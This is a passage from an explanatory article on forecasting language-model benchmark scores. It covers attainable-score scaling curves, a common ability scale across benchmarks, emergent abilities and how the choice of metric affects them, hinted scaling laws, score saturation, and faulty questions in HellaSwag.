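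High scores on this benchmark may partly reflect memorization. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, OpenAI warned that models had seen some of the solutions in training. A forecast of the score can therefore be correct even if the agents are less skilled than the forecaster expected.

### Scores attainable after further training

Most models in use have been post-trained, for example to follow instructions or solve problems with checkable answers. The quality of this training varies so much that models built on the same base can score very differently. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimated how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than the average score.

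They fitted a sigmoid to the scores of thousands of post-trained models so that about 98% of the models at each level of compute would fall on or below it. To do this, the fitting procedure penalises a point above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below. They did not use the highest score at each level, because a single unusual model can set it. For example, a model built on Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%.

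For 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves give scores of 83% on IFEval (a test of following precise instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Base models were close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on IFEval and MATH, where post-training helps most.

To test whether the curves hold over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a lenient test, because a curve drawn far above every model would have 100% of them beneath it and also be off by only 2 points. On a more informative measure, which takes distance from the curve into account, the sigmoid had about a fifth less error than a flat line that ignored compute. Both checks stayed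 within the range of compute covered by the earlier models, so they did not test whether the curves extend to larger models.

Mathematics was the main exception. Between the start and end of the data, the estimated score attainable by a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on the hard MATH problems, compared with 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A forecast that treated the early MATH curve as a limit would have been far too low.

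In the same data, three components again explained about 95% of the variance, but only the first clearly rose with compute. The attainable levels of the other two were almost flat. Ruan and colleagues had found looser but generally linear trends in these components within families. Both results can be true, since each family may follow its own slope while the best level across all families stays about the same. Either way, compute predicts a model's general level much better than its particular strengths.

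### A common scale for models and benchmarks

Principal components require a nearly complete table, with every model tested on the same benchmarks. Over longer periods no such table exists, because evaluators drop old tests and add harder ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked with 179 models and 38 benchmarks, including HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their method gives each model an ability A and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, related by

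score = σ(s(A − D)).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases.

Two benchmarks can be placed on the same scale if some models have scores on both. Setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 fixes the scale. If an older model scores 80% on WinoGrande, its ability is about 1.4, because σ(1.4) is 0.80. If it scores 20% on a harder test that also has slope 1, that test's difficulty is 1.4 above the model's ability, or 2.8. A newer model that has been run only on the harder test and scores 50% has an ability of 2.8, so the formula predicts that it would score 94% on WinoGrande. In practice the slope is also unknown, so linking two benchmarks requires several models with scores on both, and a computer fits all the values together.

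The basic formula lets scores range from 0 to 100%, which describes WinoGrande poorly because guessing already gives 50%. It still explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

Epoch AI bases its Epoch Capabilities Index on this method, using results from 41 benchmarks. The index uses more convenient units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers evaluate AI. Epoch also publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark.

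A single scale makes sense only if benchmarks rank models in much the same order. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Part of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. The same caution applies to Ruan and colleagues' table, where the first component explains 80% of the variance, because the models range from 70 million to 180 billion parameters. Such figures show that strong models beat weak ones on nearly every benchmark, but they are less useful for predicting which of two similar models will do better on a particular test.

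Ho and colleagues found differences of this kind. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. People fit the scale even less well. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles unrelated to the ARC science questions, and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single number can't describe both patterns, so the analysis uses four skill axes.

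Ho and colleagues also used the long time series to make a simple forecast. The ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If that trend continues, ability will reach about 4.4 by October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. When they repeated the forecast using only data up to September 2024, their prediction for the following year was slightly too low. They chose that date to make the test difficult, because it fell just before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

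They also used the scale to estimate how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given ability was falling. Their central estimate was about sixfold a year, but the plausible range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold. At the central rate, a compute curve fitted to models from two years earlier would overstate the compute needed for that ability by a factor of about 36.

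## How sudden improvement and saturation limit the forecasts

A sigmoid is almost flat at both ends, so models with very different amounts of training compute can have nearly the same score there. Forecasts based on such scores are very sensitive to small errors in them. Suppose one model gets 1 question in 1,000 right on a test where guessing scores nothing, and a second model with ten times the compute gets 5 right. A sigmoid through these two scores predicts 39% for a model with a thousand times the compute of the second. If the first model had got 2 questions right instead of 1, the prediction would be 7%.

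### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) documents dozens of abilities that larger models have and smaller ones do not, which it calls emergent. Scores stay near chance as compute grows and then rise well above it, so extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted the rise.

Arithmetic is a well-known example of sudden improvement. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of short sums and multiplications until the 13-billion-parameter model, which used about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP to rise above that level. On three-digit addition, accuracy was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion, according to an earlier study quoted in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). GPT-3's largest model used nearly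 14 times as much compute as the next largest, so these scores cannot show how steeply accuracy rose between those two sizes.

A long flat stretch can also lead researchers to the wrong explanation. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models still scored at chance with up to 5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM then scored above chance with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, without the changes they had proposed.

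HellaSwag, ARC and WinoGrande do not appear in Wei and colleagues' table of emergent abilities. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis in which Sun and Wang found no sharp jump on any of the three benchmarks among 1,186 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. However, pooling so many differently trained models could hide a jump within one family. The answer format also affects how long scores stay flat before they rise, since small models usually score above chance when evaluated on full answer texts but can remain at chance when they must choose a lettered option.

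### Whether the metric creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported jumps come from how answers are scored. An arithmetic answer usually counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, a five-token answer is right with probability p⁵.

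| Success per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Success per token rises by the same amount from the first row to the second as from the second to the third, and the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. Accuracy, however, rises by 14 points and then by 42. The formula is only approximate because, as the researchers acknowledge, real errors are not independent.

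Multiple-choice accuracy can also make gradual improvement look sudden, because a model scores 1 if it gives the right answer the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Suppose the probability of the right answer to a two-option question rises from 0.40 to 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51 across four models. The first three models score 0 and the fourth scores 1. The Brier score, here the squared gap between the probability and 1, falls gradually from 0.36 to 0.30, 0.26 and 0.24.

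Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wholly correct answers, the same outputs improved gradually with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models were above chance. A short test can easily miss such low accuracy. A model that gets each token right 30% of the time would get a five-token answer right only 0.2% of the time, and would most likely score zero on 100 questions.

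Over 92% of the BIG-Bench results that Wei had labelled emergent by hand used one of two metrics, exact match or all-or-nothing multiple choice. This fits the argument that the choice of metric produces the jumps. But if these metrics are very common in BIG-Bench, many of the jumps would appear under them anyway, so the figure means little without the share of all BIG-Bench results that use them.

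Berti and colleagues object that a smoother metric may not measure the intended skill. If the right answer to a sum is 9724, an answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7000. They also note that the graphs based on more test questions have a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to almost 100% look gradual.

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the metric explained the sudden improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved even among models whose accuracy was near chance, but it could not be used to predict when accuracy would start to rise. On the three multiple-choice tasks of these six, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together at first, and accuracy rose substantially once they separated. They also checked three tasks with written answers, where the jump remained under every metric BIG-Bench provided,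 including those that give partial credit.

Researchers have since found more jumps that survive a change of metric. Berti and colleagues report that Du and colleagues (2024) still saw jumps on MMLU when they used the Brier score. There are also tasks that a small enough network cannot do at all. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied chains such as "a = 3, b = a, c = b, c = ?". Under simplified assumptions about how information moves through the network, a chain of D steps needs at least log₃(2D) layers, so five steps need at least three. Changing the metric cannot remove this limit. The limit is weak, however, since by the same formula 12 layers could be enough for more than 250,000 steps. Language models usually have at least 12 layers, so the limit does little to explain their jumps.

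A 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues, also described in the survey, suggests that sudden improvement is partly due to chance. They trained at least 200 small networks at each size, changing only the random starting point. Near the size at which the ability appeared, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs grew smoothly with size, but a researcher who trained one network per size could have seen a sudden jump.

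### Predicting a jump in advance

Finding a smooth measure afterwards is easier than predicting accuracy beforehand. A forecaster could extrapolate the success rate per token from small models, but errors grow when that rate is converted to accuracy. If the forecast rate is 0.90 and the true rate is within 0.03 of it, accuracy on five-token answers could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Ruan and colleagues predicted several supposedly sudden improvements, but they used scores on other benchmarks where the weaker models had already made progress.

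van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, instead make the benchmark itself easier. They show a model part of a worked solution, either the opening portion or the whole text with some of its words hidden. The share they reveal is the hint level, H, which runs from 0 for the original test to 1 for the full solution without the final answer. They then fit one sigmoid to all the models at all hint levels, with

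β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃

as the quantity inside it. C is training compute, and the researchers fit the three β values along with a floor and a ceiling for accuracy.

In this formula, a hint has the same effect as extra compute. If β₁ is 2 per order of magnitude and β₂ is 6, half the solution adds 3 to the sum, as much as 1.5 orders of magnitude more compute would. A model trained with 10²¹ FLOP and given half the solution would then score as well as an unaided model trained with about 3 × 10²² FLOP. The small models' hinted scores therefore help determine the part of the curve that these models cannot reach on the original test. To make the forecast, the researchers set H to 0 and enter the large model's compute.

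On GSM8K, AIME (competition mathematics) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions), forecasts with hints had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for an ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models. In one case, the two smallest Qwen2.5 models scored near zero on AIME, and the ordinary sigmoid predicted almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3.0 points.

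The main comparison left out cases where all models scored zero or all scored above zero, so it covers the situations where hints are most likely to help. Only one of the five model families was built as a scaling ladder with a single data recipe. On that ladder, a version of the method that blends in a stronger model's predictions was off by 3.3 points on average. The error rose to 10.2 points when most sizes had only the original training run instead of an average over several. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that single runs can be misleading. The method also needs worked solutions, which HellaSwag and WinoGrande do not have.

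### Scores near the maximum

Near the top of the curve, forecasts of the score become more accurate, but the score contains less information about the model. Suppose ten times the compute raises a rescaled score q from 80% to 90%. Its logit, ln(q/(1 − q)), then rises by 0.81. Because the logit turns a sigmoid into a straight line, it rises by the same amount with each further tenfold increase in compute, so the next two increases take the score to 95% and then 98%. Forecasts of these scores are unlikely to be far off, but small measurement errors now correspond to large differences in compute.

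An error of one percentage point in a score q changes its logit by about 0.01/(q(1 − q)). At a score of 50%, the logit changes by 0.04. Dividing by 0.81 gives 0.05 orders of magnitude, so the implied compute changes by a factor of about 1.1. At 95%, the logit changes by 0.21 and the implied compute by a factor of about 1.8. At 99%, a score one point lower would imply about a seventh of the compute.

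Errors of this size are common. WinoGrande's public validation set has 1,267 questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 0.6 points from the choice of questions alone. Rescaling the score so that guessing, which gets 50%, counts as 0 and a perfect score stays at 100 doubles this error to 1.2 points.

Forecasts of high scores also depend on the assumed ceiling. Faulty questions can keep even an excellent model below 100%. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 100% and one with a ceiling of 95% fit the two scores above, 80% and 90%, equally well, but they give different forecasts for models with more compute than the second model.

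| Forecast | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Score with 10 times the compute | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| Score with 100 times the compute | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| Extra compute needed to reach 94% | 5 times | 23 times |

The predicted scores differ by only a few points, but the compute needed to reach 94% differs almost fivefold. Krajewski and colleagues assume in their main law that a model with unlimited compute would score 100%. They acknowledge that faulty questions may prevent this and give another version of the law with a lower maximum score.

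Combining several benchmarks does not restore the lost information. On Epoch's common scale, if a benchmark's slope is 1, a model whose ability is 5 units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 99.3%, and a model 6 units above scores 99.8%. This difference is too small to place either model on the scale, so harder tests are needed. A saturated benchmark can also distort the scale. If faulty questions limit a very strong model to 95% but the formula assumes a ceiling of 100%, the model is placed only 2.9 units above the benchmark's difficulty, however much stronger it really is.

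### Faulty questions in HellaSwag

The ceiling is hard to determine even for a benchmark as widely used as HellaSwag. Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for faults in all 10,042 validation questions, and compared a sample of its labels with those of human annotators. The model labelled 8.0% of questions as having several correct options and 1.1% as having a wrong official answer. A perfect reasoner that chose at random between two good endings in the first group, and was marked wrong on every question in the second, would score about 95%, close to the 95.6% that people scored in 2019.

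A model could score above 95% without reasoning better than people, because the machine-written wrong endings are often easy to spot. According to the audit, 85.1% of questions had wrong options with utterly implausible wording, such as a list of car seat materials that reads "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl".

The researchers also removed the scene from each question and left only the endings. On average, about 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same, but this figure includes wrong predictions, so it is not a measure of accuracy. Without the scene, the models' accuracy was still well above the 25% expected from guessing, as these approximate scores from the audit show.

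| Model | How the model answered | With the scene | Without the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | option probabilities | 46% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | option probabilities | 62% | 47% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | option probabilities | 70% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | option probabilities | 84% | 62% |
| OLMo 2 32B | option probabilities | 87% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | generated answer | 92% | 70% |
| OLMo 2 32B | generated answer | 86% | 50% |

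Models could have memorised some questions from their training data, but the researchers doubt this is the main explanation, because many wrong predictions also stayed the same. WinoGrande does not have this weakness, since Gemma 3 12B scored 49.8% without the sentence, about what guessing would give.

The Ai2 forecasts showed that HellaSwag scores can be predictable despite these faults, even if some of the improvement comes from recognising badly written endings.

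### Which models HellaSwag still separates

HellaSwag remains useful for comparing small models. In the 2026 audit, models with 1 to 2 billion parameters scored between about 41% and 70%, a range where a difference of a few points is meaningful. Early checkpoints of larger models pass through the same range during training, and they are easier to compare because HellaSwag scores fluctuate little.

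The benchmark no longer reliably ranks the two 32-billion-parameter models in the table. OLMo 2 leads by 3 points when the evaluator compares option probabilities, but Qwen 2.5 leads by 6 when the models generate their answers. If faulty questions put the ceiling near 95%, today's much stronger frontier models have only about 3 points above Qwen's 92% in which to differ.

*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) cites a 2026 analysis by Akhtar and colleagues, which found that many widely used benchmarks can no longer distinguish the leading models. In Song and Park's own experiments, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters put almost all their probability on a single option for most ARC questions, but their confidence varied more on HellaSwag.

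Models with near-perfect scores can still differ in how consistently they answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, some with images. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question, those five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

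Random errors alone would produce much of this drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. This is the same calculation as for five-token answers, and it spreads out scores bunched near the maximum, so single-try scores of 97% and 99% become 89% and 96%. The questions were also unusually hard for models, because the researchers built them from examples that at least one of five models had failed. A similar test on HellaSwag would need reworded questions, since a model scored by option probabilities gives essentially the same answer every time.
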